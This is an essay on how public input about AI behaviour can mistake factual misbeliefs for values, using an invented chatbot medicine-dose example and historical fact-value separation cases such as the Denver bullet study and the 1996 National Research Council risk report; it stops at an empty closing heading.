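# Separating facts from values when the public is asked about AI

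## How a factual mistake comes to count as a value

Companies that build AI systems, and governments that regulate them, have begun to ask the public how those systems should behave. They use surveys, panels that meet online or in person, and citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people, usually drawn by lot, work out recommendations together. Public AI input is a general name for these exercises when someone means to use the results to decide how AI systems behave or how governments control them. The sponsor of an exercise is the company or public body that pays for it and receives its results.

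Some results go into the written rules that developers set for their models. Others inform product decisions, such as whether to release a new model, or public policy. For example, in *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026), CSAIP, a US organization that combines opinion research with policy design, measured support for 79 economic policies that might address the effects of AI. Sponsors also differ in how much weight they give the results. In *Democratic AI is Possible* (2025), Ovadya, Redman and colleagues laid out a scale that runs from decisions a company or government makes alone, through public input that only informs those decisions, to results that bind the sponsor, and beyond. They noted that most leading AI developers had already tried something of the kind.

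A current example is OpenAI's Model Spec, a document that describes how the company wants its models, which power ChatGPT, to behave. OpenAI announced the latest revision on October 29, 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. It invited comment on the values in the new version and the trade-offs between them, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026). A year earlier, for *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries and gave each person between 5 and 20 prompts for which the ideal reply may be a matter of opinion. Participants ranked four candidate replies to each prompt and explained their rankings. OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same replies according to the existing Spec, found that participants agreed with that ranking about 80% of the time, and used the disagreements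 to propose changes. After an internal review, it adopted some proposals, deferred others and set others aside.

OpenAI does not expect better models to make this kind of work unnecessary. It argued in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that intelligence can often replace detailed rules where success can be tested objectively, as in mathematics, but does not by itself settle which trade-offs to make between values. That is a fair reason to ask people what they value. But when people say how a chatbot should behave, they also draw on their beliefs about chatbots, some of which are false.

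A factual premise is a belief about how things are or will be that a person's judgment about a rule or policy depends on. A value judgment is a judgment about what matters, and how much, taking the facts as given. A policy preference is a choice between rules or options, and it depends on both. For example, "chatbots often get medicine doses wrong" is a factual premise, "a poisoning is far worse than an unanswered question" is a value judgment, and "chatbots should refuse questions about doses" is a policy preference. Some philosophers doubt that factual premises and value judgments can be cleanly separated, but a rough distinction is enough to understand how a factual mistake comes to count as a value.

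The "how much" in the second definition matters because a person can hold values that conflict. John Nelson's essay in Issues in Science and Technology, *What Do We Want From AI?* (2026), cites a survey of more than 2,000 US citizens by the policy scholar Barry Bozeman, in which over 90% supported physical safety and over 80% supported access to health care. A chatbot that answers medical questions might widen access but endanger safety, so knowing that someone endorses both does not settle what the rule should be. Nelson also claims, without measuring it, that people's views of a new technology can change quickly as they learn about it, while the values behind those views stay fairly constant. If he is right, a sponsor that asks only about policy preferences is collecting the answers most likely to go out of date.

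In two surveys, policy preferences varied with factual premises. Social Europe's *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* describes an 11-country survey from spring 2024 in which demand for strict rules on workplace AI depended on what would happen to jobs. Demand was highest when job losses brought firms no extra profit, and it fell sharply when new jobs appeared alongside the losses. People on the left wanted stricter rules overall, but the job scenario shifted preferences across the political spectrum. For the second survey, Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, had the polling firm YouGov ask 51,993 Americans how well AI could perform each of 14 work tasks and how much AI involvement they would want in those tasks in their own jobs. Acceptance rose with perceived ability. This survey is larger, but its evidence is weaker because it shows only a correlation,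 and people who like AI may rate its ability more generously. Perceived ability also cannot fully explain acceptance, since nearly half of respondents wanted no AI involvement even in the tasks they thought it did best.

### The medicine-dose example

The following case is invented, and so are all its numbers. A developer needs a rule for questions about medicine doses, and it asks the public whether its chatbot should answer them or refuse. (The subject itself is realistic enough. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, a Pew Research Center report, found that 34% of US adults use chatbots for at least one health-related reason.)

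One respondent holds that a harmful error is as bad as 50 useful answers are good. Count a useful answer as +1, a harmful error as −50 and a refusal as 0, and let p be the share of answers that contain a harmful error. An answered question is then worth (1 − p) − 50p on average, so answering is better than refusing only if

50p < 1 − p, which means p < 1/51, or about 1.96%.

The respondent believes that p is 5%, so in 1,000 answers she expects 950 useful ones and 50 harmful ones. She counts each harmful answer as 50 times as bad as a useful one is good, which gives a total of 950 − 2,500 = −1,550, and she says "refuse". But suppose the true rate is 1%. Then 1,000 answers contain 990 useful ones and 10 harmful ones, the total is 990 − 500 = +490, and by her own values the chatbot should answer. The pollster records only "refuse", so the developer sees neither her value judgment (the 50) nor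 her factual premise (the 5%). If the developer concludes that she puts caution ahead of usefulness, it has mistaken a wrong guess about an error rate for one of her values.

A second respondent knows that the rate is 1% but thinks one error does as much harm as 200 useful answers do good. He also says "refuse", because in 1,000 answers the 10 errors would cancel out 2,000 useful answers, and there are only 990. The two replies look identical in the results, but better information would change only the first respondent's.

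The same arithmetic works for any ratio. Suppose a person thinks one harmful error cancels out k useful answers and believes the error rate is p. That person will say "refuse" whenever k is greater than (1 − p)/p. This threshold is 19 at a believed rate of 5% and 99 at the true rate of 1%. So if everyone believes 5%, everyone whose k lies between 19 and 99 gives an answer that their own values do not support. Even a pollster who knew that everyone believed 5% could infer only that those who said "refuse" had a k above 19. Underestimating the error rate can cause the opposite mistake. A person with a k of 200 who thinks that errors occur once in 1,000 answers will say "allow", but would say "refuse" on learning the true rate.

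The example is simpler than any real case. In it, for instance, a refusal does no harm, but a real person who gets no answer might guess the dose or ask someone less reliable. How often that happens is another factual premise, and respondents will have different hunches about it.

Real exercises leave such premises open. OpenAI acknowledged that its participants had judged replies in isolation, without weighing one principle against another. Its own reviewers then considered risks that the participants' answers could not show, including whether permissive rules might enable mass manipulation and whether the model could reliably infer a user's intent. Both are largely questions of fact, and the company answered them itself after the public had finished. That may well have improved the rules. But a sponsor that knows more than its participants may suspect that they would have chosen differently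 with better information, and this is hard to show from a list of rankings. If the results bind the sponsor, the participants' mistakes pass straight into the rule. Ovadya and colleagues therefore warned against giving more power to a process that leaves its participants uninformed.

### Why a larger sample may not help

If the developer asks enough people, some individual mistakes may cancel out. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that 1,000 people answer the dose question, and that with correct information 600 would say "allow" and 400 "refuse". Each person misjudges the error rate differently, and for one in ten on either side the mistake is large enough to change their answer. Sixty people move from "allow" to "refuse" and forty move the other way. The result is 580 to 420, still a majority for "allow", as it would be with correct information.

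Even here the mistakes do not fully cancel. The true split is 60 to 40, and a larger sample would only bring the result closer to 58 to 42. Canceling also requires people on both sides whose answers can flip. If all 1,000 respondents had the first respondent's ratio of 50, they would all say "allow" when correctly informed, and every mistake that changed an answer would add to "refuse".

Shared errors are worse. Suppose newspapers report a poisoning, and many readers come away with the same exaggerated idea of how often chatbots get doses wrong. Of the 600 people who would say "allow" with correct information, 240 now say "refuse", and nobody switches the other way, so the poll comes out at 640 to 360 for refusing. If the developer repeats the poll with 100,000 people who have read the same stories, the margin of sampling error will fall from about 3 percentage points to about 0.3, but the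 result will still be about 64% for refusing because many people in the larger sample have the same mistaken idea.

The same limit applies to the margin of 0.6 points that Anthropic gives for its national results, which accounts for chance in who was sampled, not for whether those people were right about AI. Anthropic found that 54% of people who use AI at work every day worry about job loss, against 70% of those who do not use AI at all. It suggested several explanations, including that experience shows people what AI cannot do. If so, non-users may share a mistaken belief. But the gap could also come from differences in who takes up AI, and the survey results cannot distinguish between these explanations. There is still some reason to expect shared errors about AI. People who have never used a system have to rely on what they hear about it, and many hear the same things. And when developers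 replace their models every few months, a belief that was accurate about last year's chatbot becomes wrong for everyone who still holds it.

Another possible remedy is to test respondents on the facts and discard those who fail, but this can distort the result if knowledge of AI is related to values, as it may well be. Suppose that 400 of the 1,000 respondents know that the error rate is 1%, and each has a k of 30. The other 600 believe it is 5%, and each has a k of 150, perhaps because they are older, take more medicines and have more to lose from a wrong dose. With correct information, the 400 would say "allow" and the 600 would still say "refuse", since 150 is above the threshold of 99. If the developer discards the 600, it will find unanimous support for answering. The result then leaves out the values of people whose mistake about the error rate did not change their answer.

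The Pew survey gives a rough idea of whom a filter for knowledge might exclude. When Kikuchi and colleagues asked whether chatbots help or hurt people who use them for loneliness, depression or stress, at least four in ten adults aged 65 and older said they were not sure, far more than among younger adults. If an organizer instead kept only people who had used chatbots for health, the group would lean toward adults under 50, college graduates and people with high incomes. It would also lean toward people enthusiastic about AI, since 60% of adults who are more excited than concerned about AI use chatbots for health, compared with 21% of those who are more concerned than excited. These figures are only a stand-in for knowledge, because being unsure is different from being mistaken, and people can use a chatbot without knowing its error rate. But they suggest that selecting people for knowledge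 could easily end up selecting them by age, income or attitude.

### Where a design can intervene

A sponsor that wants people's values without their factual mistakes therefore has to change the process. It can do so at six points, and the dose question can illustrate each.

- It can decide who answers which question, so that pharmacists and engineers estimate the error rate while the public says how many useful answers one harmful error outweighs.
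- It can choose what to ask first, and find out what people want a medical chatbot to achieve before it mentions any rule.
- It can give people information before they answer, as organizers do in a deliberative poll, where a sample of the public takes the same survey before and after reading about the subject, discussing it and questioning experts.
- It can have someone check the factual claims that participants make to one another while they talk.
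- It can stipulate the fact inside the question, by asking what the chatbot should do if 1 in 100 of its answers contained a harmful error.
- It can choose how to combine the answers, for example by putting the experts' estimate of p into the inequality together with each respondent's own k.

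## Giving the facts to experts and the values to the public

If pharmacists can measure how often a chatbot gets doses wrong and the public can only guess, a sponsor can stop asking the public about it. In the strictest version of this idea, one group answers the factual questions, another answers the value questions, and a formula or an official combines the answers. Two researchers tried it in a dispute over police ammunition in the 1970s, and others have proposed versions for power lines, energy policy and AI.

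### The Denver bullet study

In 1974 the Denver police department wanted to change its handgun ammunition because it thought its round-nosed bullets had too little "stopping effectiveness", meaning that a person hit by one might still be able to shoot back. The police chief recommended a hollow-point bullet, which he said would flatten on impact and so stop people more reliably, penetrate less and ricochet less. Opponents, including the American Civil Liberties Union and minority groups, said that these were outlawed "dum-dum" bullets and caused worse injuries. A proposed law, the *Ordinance to Prohibit the use of hollow-pointed ammunition by Denver Police* (1974), would have banned their use.

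Both sides looked to ballistics experts for support, according to *Kenneth R. Hammond’s contributions to the study of judgment and decision making* (Dhami and Mumpower, 2018). But everyone was arguing for or against each bullet as a whole. An expert who backed a bullet was therefore also deciding how much injury the police should be willing to cause, and an official who backed one was also guessing at ballistics. In a study published in 1976, the psychologist Kenneth Hammond and his colleague Leonard Adelman separated the factual questions from the value questions as follows.

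1. They found out from policy makers what mattered in a bullet. The answer was three effects: stopping effectiveness, the probability of serious injury and the probability of harm to bystanders.
2. Ballistics experts rated the bullets on each effect.
3. Hammond and Adelman gave each effect a weight, which stands for how much it matters, and combined the weights with the ratings.

A bullet's score is the sum of each weight times the matching rating:

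score = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃

With equal weights, this identified a bullet that stopped people better than the standard one and was less likely to cause serious injury or threaten bystanders. That was possible because stopping effectiveness depended largely on the width of the entry wound, while the danger to bystanders depended largely on how far the bullet penetrated. The police department and the city council accepted the bullet, and the police began using it.

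Denver was an easy case in one respect, because the new bullet did better than the old one on all three effects and would have scored higher under any positive weights. People could support the change without settling their disagreement about how much injury was acceptable. The weights could still affect the choice among the new bullets, but the outcome is weak evidence about disputes in which every option is worse than some other option on something people care about.

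The dose question from the previous section is more like that. Suppose that experts rate three possible rules from 0 to 100, where higher is better. A patient who lives far from any pharmacy gives access a weight of 0.6, safety 0.3 and privacy 0.1. A nurse who has treated overdoses gives access 0.2, safety 0.7 and privacy 0.1. (All the numbers are invented.)

| Rule for the chatbot | Access | Safety | Privacy | Patient's score | Nurse's score |
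|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everyone | 90 | 40 | 80 | 74 | 54 |
| Answer after the user uploads a prescription | 60 | 80 | 20 | 62 | 70 |
| Refuse and refer the user to a pharmacist | 20 | 90 | 70 | 46 | 74 |

For example, the patient's score for answering everyone is 0.6 × 90 + 0.3 × 40 + 0.1 × 80 = 74. The nurse ranks the three rules in the opposite order from the patient, although both accept every rating. A developer that sees their weights knows that better information about error rates would not resolve their disagreement.

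According to Dhami and Mumpower's summary, Adelman later concluded from Denver and similar cases that technical experts should be responsible for factual judgments, policy makers should be responsible for value judgments, and an explicit method should combine the two. He also recommended showing people what their own judgments imply. The nurse, for instance, might reconsider after seeing that only four points separate refusing from asking for a prescription. Because Adelman gave the value judgments to policy makers, a sponsor of public AI input who follows his approach makes a further choice by giving those judgments to the public instead.

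### The science court

The Denver method needs experts who can produce a usable set of ratings, but in many disputes the experts are on opposite sides. The science court was a proposal for such cases. Scientists from each side would argue over the disputed facts before expert judges, who would report on the facts and leave the policy to others. For a planned nuclear power plant, the judges might rule on how many cancers a year it would cause, but not on how many cancers people should accept in return for the electricity.

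Before the judges heard anything, a referee would collect each side's factual claims and evidence, find out which claims both sides accepted, and try to reword the rest so that someone could test them. In *Separating Disputes over Facts from Disputes over Values*, the sociologist Allan Mazur, writing with Marino and Becker, thought that much could go wrong at this stage. Suppose someone claims that apple juice is harmful. To reject the claim, the judges would need evidence about every possible kind of harm, which they will never have. They could not clear apple juice in their report, and readers might take that as a reason to worry about it. Or suppose a critic of supersonic aircraft claims that the exhaust would reduce ozone by "up to 20 percent". Even a tiny reduction would make this true. Mazur thought that experts under attack tend to choose wording that the other side cannot easily refute,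 usually without meaning to deceive.

Mazur tested the referee's job on a real dispute over whether the electric and magnetic fields around high-voltage power lines were dangerous. He wrote to the lines' main technical critics, Marino and Becker, and to four experts who thought the fields were not hazardous. The two critics first claimed that such fields can affect the human body, that they probably do so near power lines, and that nobody can show these effects to be harmless. Most of the other experts objected that these claims were vague and untestable. The critics then claimed that people exposed to the field of a 765-kilovolt line for as little as five years would be more likely to differ from unexposed people in growth, stress, heart and nervous system function, and behavior, and they listed measurements for each. Two of the four experts found this specific enough to disagree with. A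 third said it was still almost impossible to judge, and the fourth did not comment.

The exchange also cleared up a misunderstanding. The critics had believed that one of their opponents considered any biological effect impossible, but he told Mazur that he did not. The dispute had been running for about three years, with almost no direct contact between the two sides.

Mazur then failed to get the experts to debate. Those who thought the lines safe did not want to take part in anything like a science court. One called its adversarial method "anti-science", one feared that it would give the critics' arguments undeserved credibility, and another worried that an untested court might contradict bodies such as the National Academy of Sciences. Mazur suggested the simpler explanation that a debate was more likely to help their opponents than them.

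Mazur called the attempt to separate facts from values largely successful. That seems fair for the wording of the claims, though two of the six experts later became his coauthors, and no judges ever heard the case. The refusal to debate may matter more for AI. A referee could probably turn "chatbots give dangerous doses" into "this model makes a harmful error in more than 1% of its answers to these 5,000 questions". But a developer that already sells the model would, like the experts who thought the power lines safe, have little to gain from a public hearing, and it may also hold the data that the judges would need.

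### The three-step procedure

Hammond and Adelman took their list of effects from policy makers. But when many groups have a stake in a decision, they may not accept a list that officials wrote. *Public participation in decision making* (Renn, Webler and colleagues, 1993) therefore divides the work among three kinds of participants.

**Organized interests supply the criteria.** Researchers interview representatives of every group with a stake in the decision and arrange each group's concerns in a "value tree", with general values at the top and specific, measurable criteria at the bottom. They then merge these into a joint tree. A group that dislikes a criterion can give it a weight of zero, but it stays in the tree. The groups do not weigh the criteria against one another for the final decision, because Renn and colleagues expected each group to pick whatever weights made its favorite option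 win.

**Experts estimate how each option performs on each criterion.** They do this in a "Group Delphi", a workshop of one or two days. Groups of three or four experts fill in the same questionnaire, and the groups whose answers lie furthest from the median must defend them in front of everyone. The organizers then mix the groups and repeat the exercise until the answers stop changing. This produces a range of defensible estimates for each option, along with the reasons for any remaining disagreement.

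**Randomly chosen citizens evaluate the options.** Panels of about 25 people meet for three to five days and are usually paid. They hear from experts and interest groups, rate the options and weight the criteria. They can add criteria but cannot delete any. The researchers calculate a weighted sum for each participant, much as in the table above. If the option with the highest score is not the one the participant prefers, the researchers ask the participant to look for a value that the calculation may have missed. The final recommendation rests on the citizens' overall judgment, not on the sums.

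The largest trial that Renn and colleagues describe began in 1982, when West Germany's research ministry wanted to know which of four energy scenarios the public preferred. Thirteen interest groups produced 141 criteria, and about 30 experts estimated how each scenario would perform on them. Then 24 citizen panels in seven communities each spent four days on the results. They unanimously rejected the scenario with a high energy supply and preferred conservation and efficiency. They considered nuclear power undesirable but necessary for some time, and they wanted stricter rules for fossil fuels even if energy became more expensive.

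These positions are fairly subtle, and an ordinary poll could easily miss the trade-off in the last one. But only 20% of the people invited took part. They resembled the country in age, gender and education, though hardly any self-employed people could spare four days. An advisory board of scientists, administrators and interest-group representatives then reviewed the project. The board valued the work on criteria and the expert workshop, but several reviewers doubted that the citizens' recommendations, the step that gives the values to the public, should carry any authority. They argued that the citizens were accountable to nobody, that organizers could manipulate them, and that untrained people could not handle complex data. Other reviewers were more enthusiastic, and Renn and colleagues, who had helped to develop the procedure, called the study a success while admitting that success was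 hard to measure.

In 1988 New Jersey's environmental department asked for the first American trial of the procedure, on a plan to spread sewage sludge on a university research farm. Local groups showed little interest, so the researchers replaced the first step with a literature review and interviews. Nine experts rated the risks. The citizens were supposed to recommend conditions for the permit, but the owners of neighboring land made clear that they opposed the project altogether. The participants kept meeting without the researchers and recommended rejecting the plan, and the university withdrew it.

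Renn and colleagues attributed this partly to American distrust of ready-made procedures, and they suggested meeting participants two weeks beforehand to discuss the agenda. Another explanation is that the sponsor asked how to spread the sludge, when the residents wanted to decide whether it should be spread at all. Renn and colleagues concluded that their panels are a poor fit for yes-or-no decisions and for decisions whose burdens fall mainly on one group. A developer's decision about whether to release a model might be unsuitable for both reasons.

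The US National Research Council rejected any fixed sequence of analysis and deliberation. In *Integrating Analysis and Deliberation*, it could not recommend the procedure with confidence because people had not used it often enough by 1996.

### What AI assemblies might leave to engineers

In August 2026 a proposal for citizens' assemblies on AI divided the work in a similar way. An assembly would say in advance what society values and how much risk it will accept, and would later review whether institutions had acted legitimately. It would not diagnose technical incidents, because assemblies are too slow and their members usually lack the specialized knowledge required. Sharing the technical details with an assembly could also create new risks. In an emergency, officials would decide what to do, within limits that an assembly had helped to set beforehand.

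An assembly might decide that a company must suspend its chatbot's medical answers if harmful errors rise above 1 in 1,000. If an update then made the chatbot recommend adult doses for children, engineers would find the fault, the company would suspend the answers, and some months later the assembly would consider whether the company had acted quickly enough.

The proposal rests on argument, and its main precedent is the French Citizens' Convention for Climate. That assembly turned a long-term emissions target into concrete policies, which is some evidence that citizens can apply their values to a goal. It doesn't show that they can review an incident, which may be harder. Whether the company acted quickly enough depends on when it learned of the fault and what it could have done, and an assembly would have to get those facts from whoever diagnosed the fault. If the company's own engineers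 did, the company would be supplying the evidence used to judge it.

### Who decides what the experts rate?

Experts who choose which effects to rate are making value judgments even if they don't set the weights, because leaving an effect out has the same result as giving it a weight of zero. Removing the privacy column from the table above lowers the nurse's score for asking for a prescription from 70 to 68 and the score for refusing from 74 to 67. This changes the nurse's first choice, although the remaining ratings and weights are the same. A pharmacist who drew up the table might leave out privacy without meaning to favor any option.

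Counting two similar effects separately can also tilt the result. In Denver, the experts' ratings for serious injury and for harm to bystanders rose and fell almost together, so equal weights gave two-thirds of the total to what was, judging by the ratings, almost a single consideration. That may have been right, since a suspect and a bystander can both be hurt. But someone who thought stopping a gunman was as important as the other two effects combined would have wanted to give it a weight of one half, not one third.

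Experts seem to choose different effects than the public would. Renn, Webler and Johnson observed in *Public Participation in Hazard Management* that professional risk managers mainly look at expected losses over time, while the public cares more about long-term effects, unfair siting, personal control and how quickly a technology spreads. In a small example from New Jersey, experts were convinced that residents would worry about odor, traffic and contaminated groundwater. The residents mainly worried that people would come to see their farming community as a "waste dump" and that pollutants would damage the farmland in the long run. They also cared about fairness, and even perfectly accurate estimates of odor and traffic would not have addressed any of these concerns.

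Defenders of the split can reply that this is a reason to take the list away from the experts, as Hammond and Adelman did and as Renn and colleagues did, and let the public or its representatives say what matters before anyone measures it. I think the split does require this, but it doesn't fully solve the problem, because somebody still has to turn "safety" into something an expert can count.

 In the three-step procedure the research team does this, and the interest groups then check its work.

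Mazur answered this too. He thought critics were wrong to demand a total separation, because only blatant value statements need to stay out of the factual claims, and values that every side shares can remain. Everyone agrees that poisoning is bad, for instance, so experts can count "harmful errors" without taking sides. His argument works less well when the sides disagree about what counts as harm, as they might over a correct answer that frightens a patient into skipping a medicine. The public would then have to define harm before the experts could count it.

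Defenders also say that leaving facts and values mixed together leads to what *Making Better use of Scientific Knowledge* (1992) calls "wasted knowledge and unnecessary dispute". The Denver case supports them, since a better bullet largely removed the choice the two sides had been fighting over. But the strict order of the three-step procedure causes a problem, because the experts have already finished their ratings when citizens add a criterion. Experts who attend as witnesses can offer an opinion on the spot, but the organizers would have to send the question back to get an estimate as careful as the others.

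## Analysis and deliberation in turns: the 1996 National Research Council report

In the three-step procedure, citizens see the experts' estimates only once the experts have finished them. A committee of the US National Research Council, which advises the federal government on science, wanted the two groups to take turns instead. *Understanding Risk* (1996), the committee's book about decisions on hazards such as toxic waste and contaminated water, proposed that the people affected by a decision should help choose what the experts study, look at the results, and then give the experts new questions.

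### Why a better summary was not enough

The committee was arguing against an approach that the Council itself had helped establish. In 1983 the Council published *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, known in the field as the Red Book. It separated risk assessment, which is finding out how dangerous something is, from risk management, which is deciding what to do about it. To assess a chemical, scientists establish whether it causes harm, how the harm grows with the dose, and how much of it people take in. They then combine these results into an estimate of how many people will fall ill, a step the Red Book called "risk characterization". According to the National Research Council's *The Idea of Risk Characterization*, the first chapter of the 1996 book, the Red Book held that this step needed no new scientific knowledge and very little judgment. In this view, the experts summarize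 their finished work and hand the summary to whoever decides. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) still described the step in almost the same words in 1995.

The committee's original task was to improve the summary. It concluded that even an excellent summary would often fail because researchers had studied the wrong question. In 1994, for example, the EPA completed a $6 million reassessment of dioxin, a toxic pollutant, that drew on an estimated $1 billion of research. Scientists still disagreed about how strongly dioxin causes cancer, but the committee doubted that agreement would have helped much. An official deciding where to put a waste incinerator must consider many chemicals besides dioxin and many harms besides cancer, and the neighbors may care most about whether a town with several toxic sites should get another.

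The committee therefore distinguished "getting the science right", which means using sound data and methods, from "getting the right science", which means studying the questions the decision depends on. A developer would achieve only the first if it measured its chatbot's dose errors precisely when people mainly wanted to know who could read their medical questions.

The operators of an incinerator in East Liverpool, Ohio, ran test burns to reduce uncertainty about its emissions, but the controversy grew. Draft results put the cancer risk for a nearby resident below 1 in a million. Some opponents, however, objected to the order of events, which a lower emissions figure could not change. They argued that by the time anyone had test results, so much money would have gone into the plant that the government could not refuse it, whatever the results were.

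The 1996 committee acknowledged that the Red Book had itself warned that separating assessors from regulators could cause delays and make risk estimates harder to interpret. The committee also thought the older view had suited its time. When Congress had already decided which harms counted, an agency mostly had to find out whether a chemical caused them. By the 1990s agencies were facing problems, such as how to restore an ecosystem, in which nobody had settled what the question was. The committee kept the distinction between assessment and management for some purposes, including protecting scientists from political pressure.

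### What the committee proposed

The committee defined analysis as answering factual questions with rigorous methods that experts have developed and others can repeat. Deliberation is discussion, reflection and persuasion, through which people raise issues, consider them together and reach decisions. The committee summed up how the two relate as "deliberation frames analysis and analysis informs deliberation". For example, residents might say they are worried about their wells, and a hydrologist would test the water. The residents might then notice that all the samples came from the wet season and ask for more from the dry season.

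Experts and the public can both contribute to analysis and deliberation. Experts deliberate when they argue about what the evidence means, and residents can supply facts. The National Research Council's *Context*, a chapter from a later review, cites a federal commission's point that some groups take in more of a chemical than others because of their jobs or diets. Risk assessors had often not asked these groups.

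The committee set four requirements for any description of a risk.

- It should start from the decision that people have to make, not from whatever data happen to exist.
- It should cover everything that significantly concerns the people involved, which may include fairness or property values as well as health.
- It should come out of both analysis and deliberation, with suitable input from those who have an interest in the decision or will feel its effects.
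- The effort should fit the decision. A permit that resembles a thousand earlier permits needs far less than a national store for nuclear waste.

The committee left value judgments to the participants. It wrote that no amount of analysis can determine whether a 30% lifetime risk of cancer for one person is better or worse than a 15% risk for each of two people. The expected number of cancers is 0.3 either way, so somebody has to decide whether it is worse to concentrate the risk on one person or to expose a second. The committee thought specialists should give the people making that decision as much relevant knowledge as they can.

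Hammond and Adelman could have accepted all of this. The committee differed from them, and more sharply from the Red Book, over whether the two activities belong in separate stages. In *Integrating Analysis and Deliberation* it called it a misunderstanding to think that deliberation begins when the analysis is complete. People have to deliberate about which harms to study before anyone can study them, and about which assumptions are reasonable while the work is going on. (The committee also thought that those assumptions could carry values of their own.)

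### Choosing a site for a power plant

In the late 1980s the Florida Power Corporation needed a site for a large coal-fired power plant. It expected close public scrutiny and did not want to choose a site alone and then have to defend it. So it set up two groups, one of its own managers and staff, and one of eight prominent outsiders, including officials, academics, an environmental attorney and people from environmental and business groups. Consultants helped each group list and weight criteria, then scored the sites with a weighted sum, much as Hammond and Adelman had scored bullets. The National Research Council's *Six Cases in Risk Analysis and Characterization* describes what happened over more than 18 months.

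Staff and consultants first ruled out unsuitable land across Florida and the southern parts of Georgia and Alabama, which left 172 areas. The company group then weighted its criteria. The advisers changed the company's list and set their own weights. The company group looked at the advisers' reasons and revised its weights. Some of the weights, out of a total of about 100, were as follows:

| Criterion | Company, at first | Advisers | Company, revised |
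|---|---|---|---|
| Disruption of wetlands | 54 | 15 | 14 |
| Effect on surface water quality | 11 | 15 | 19 |
| Closeness to land already disturbed | not used | 19 | 11 |
| Effect on the county's tax base | 3 | 10 | 11 |
| Closeness to urban areas | 6 | 0 | 11 |

At first the company group gave wetlands more weight than everything else combined. After hearing the advisers, it cut that weight by about three-quarters. The groups still disagreed on some points, and they moved further apart on urban areas. But when the consultants ranked the 172 areas with each set of weights, 59 were selected using the advisers' weights and 57 using the company's revised weights, and 55 areas were on both lists. All 61 areas on either list went forward.

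The company cut the 61 sites to 21 without the advisers, who had limited time. The advisers returned for the next phase and added two more criteria, which reduced the list to six. One favored sites where the plant could serve another purpose, such as making use of damaged land, and the other favored places with enough people nearby to provide roads and services. In the last phase, both groups confirmed the ranking of the six and chose one preferred site and two alternates.

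The criterion about disturbed land probably mattered most. The company had been looking for places far from people. The advisers feared that a plant in untouched country would bring sprawl, and after much discussion they turned this concern into something the consultants could measure. The site that both groups finally recommended was remote but already damaged. If the consultants had collected the company's weights once and calculated the rest, they would have used the 54 for wetlands and never measured disturbance.

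When the Council described the case, licensing was proceeding unopposed, and two advisers who might ordinarily have fought the company had publicly supported the process. But eight prominent people do not represent the public, and the consultants had drafted the first list of criteria with company staff to save time. The advisers were also choosing where a coal plant should go, a narrower question than whether to build one.

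### California's separate committees

The California Comparative Risk Project began in 1992 with the strict separation that the committee opposed. The state wanted to rank environmental problems by risk so that it could deal with the worst first. Three technical committees, working independently, would rank the risks to human health, to ecosystems and to social welfare. Three others would consider what the state could do about the problems and what the law and the economy would allow. The two sets of committees would combine their work near the end, at a two-day symposium.

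Critics soon objected that the technical rankings could not be purely technical, pointing in particular to the use of total risk across the population. Suppose (with invented numbers) that two pollutants each cause 10 cancers a year in a state of 30 million people. The first spreads the cases evenly, so each resident's risk is 1 in 3 million. The second causes all 10 in a town of 5,000, where the risk is 1 in 500. A scientist who ranks the two pollutants equally because their total cases are equal has decided, perhaps without noticing, that the distribution does not matter.

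The state changed the design by creating a committee on environmental justice, bringing critics of conventional risk analysis into the project, and having the technical and social committees exchange work throughout. Fairness in how risks are distributed became a criterion for ranking threats to health and welfare. The environmental justice committee also wanted credit for preventing pollution, but did not get it.

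Each technical committee reached surprising agreement, given how varied its members were. But people argued over some of the welfare effects the project counted, such as "peace of mind", and the project's statewide advisory committee declined to merge the three rankings into one. Some trade organizations complained to the press and the governor's office that California was playing down science in favor of people's fears and opinions. It was an election year, and the state released the report without publicizing it and apparently never used the rankings to set priorities. The redesign brought a neglected question into the analysis, but it also gave opponents an easy way to dismiss the result as unscientific. The Council worried that people who had volunteered a lot of time would be harder to recruit again.

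### Agreeing on a rule for drinking water without agreeing on the problem

Water companies add chlorine to kill microbes. The chlorine also reacts with organic matter in the water, and some of the by-products cause cancer. By 1992 the EPA had promised, in a legal settlement, to propose a limit on these by-products by June 1994, but it thought its data were too weak to defend any particular limit in court. It therefore invited 18 people, including water suppliers, environmentalists and consumer advocates, to negotiate a rule.

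The negotiators disagreed about what the problem was. The EPA saw a trade-off between two risks, because less chlorine would mean fewer by-products but perhaps more microbes. Some members thought this missed a better option. If suppliers kept organic matter out of reservoirs, or filtered it out before adding chlorine, there would be much less for the chlorine to react with. So the group set aside the question of how to define the problem and listed what a good rule would have to do. Among other things, it should protect health, treat communities fairly, take account of vulnerable people, be affordable, and be possible to explain to the public. Everyone could work with this list, whichever account of the problem they favored.

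At the first session, the negotiators asked a technical group working for them to compare the available treatment technologies. Three weeks later, the group presented a scheme of 31 treatment scenarios and had finished evaluating 10 of them. It also estimated what treatment would cost each household. When the negotiators asked for the national cost, the group replied that it could not estimate this without better data on untreated water.

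The negotiators' value judgment about fairness raised a factual question, which led to the same gap in the data. Suppose a rule requires every supplier to remove 99.99% of viruses, and (with invented numbers) one town's raw water contains 1,000,000 viruses per tank while another's contains 1,000. If both suppliers obey the rule, the first town's treated water will contain 100 viruses per tank and the second's only 0.1. To find out how unequal the protection would be, the negotiators needed to know how raw water varied across the country, and nobody had measured that properly.

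They dealt with the missing data by proposing three rules. One set provisional limits on by-products, and another strengthened surface water treatment. The third required large suppliers to test their water and report the results, so that a second negotiation a few years later could revise the limits. Members who wanted stricter limits insisted on writing very low ones into the draft for that second round, to make sure everyone would return to negotiate.

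A group could leave the negotiation if it expected to do better elsewhere. The representative of small, mostly rural suppliers left and lobbied Congress instead, apparently with some success in the Senate, though the bill failed for unrelated reasons. The National Research Council's accounts of the outcome do not quite match. *Six Cases* describes the proposed rules as under final review in 1996, while *Implementing the New Approach* lists this negotiation, alongside California, as a process whose conclusions the wider political system overturned.

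### How strong is the evidence?

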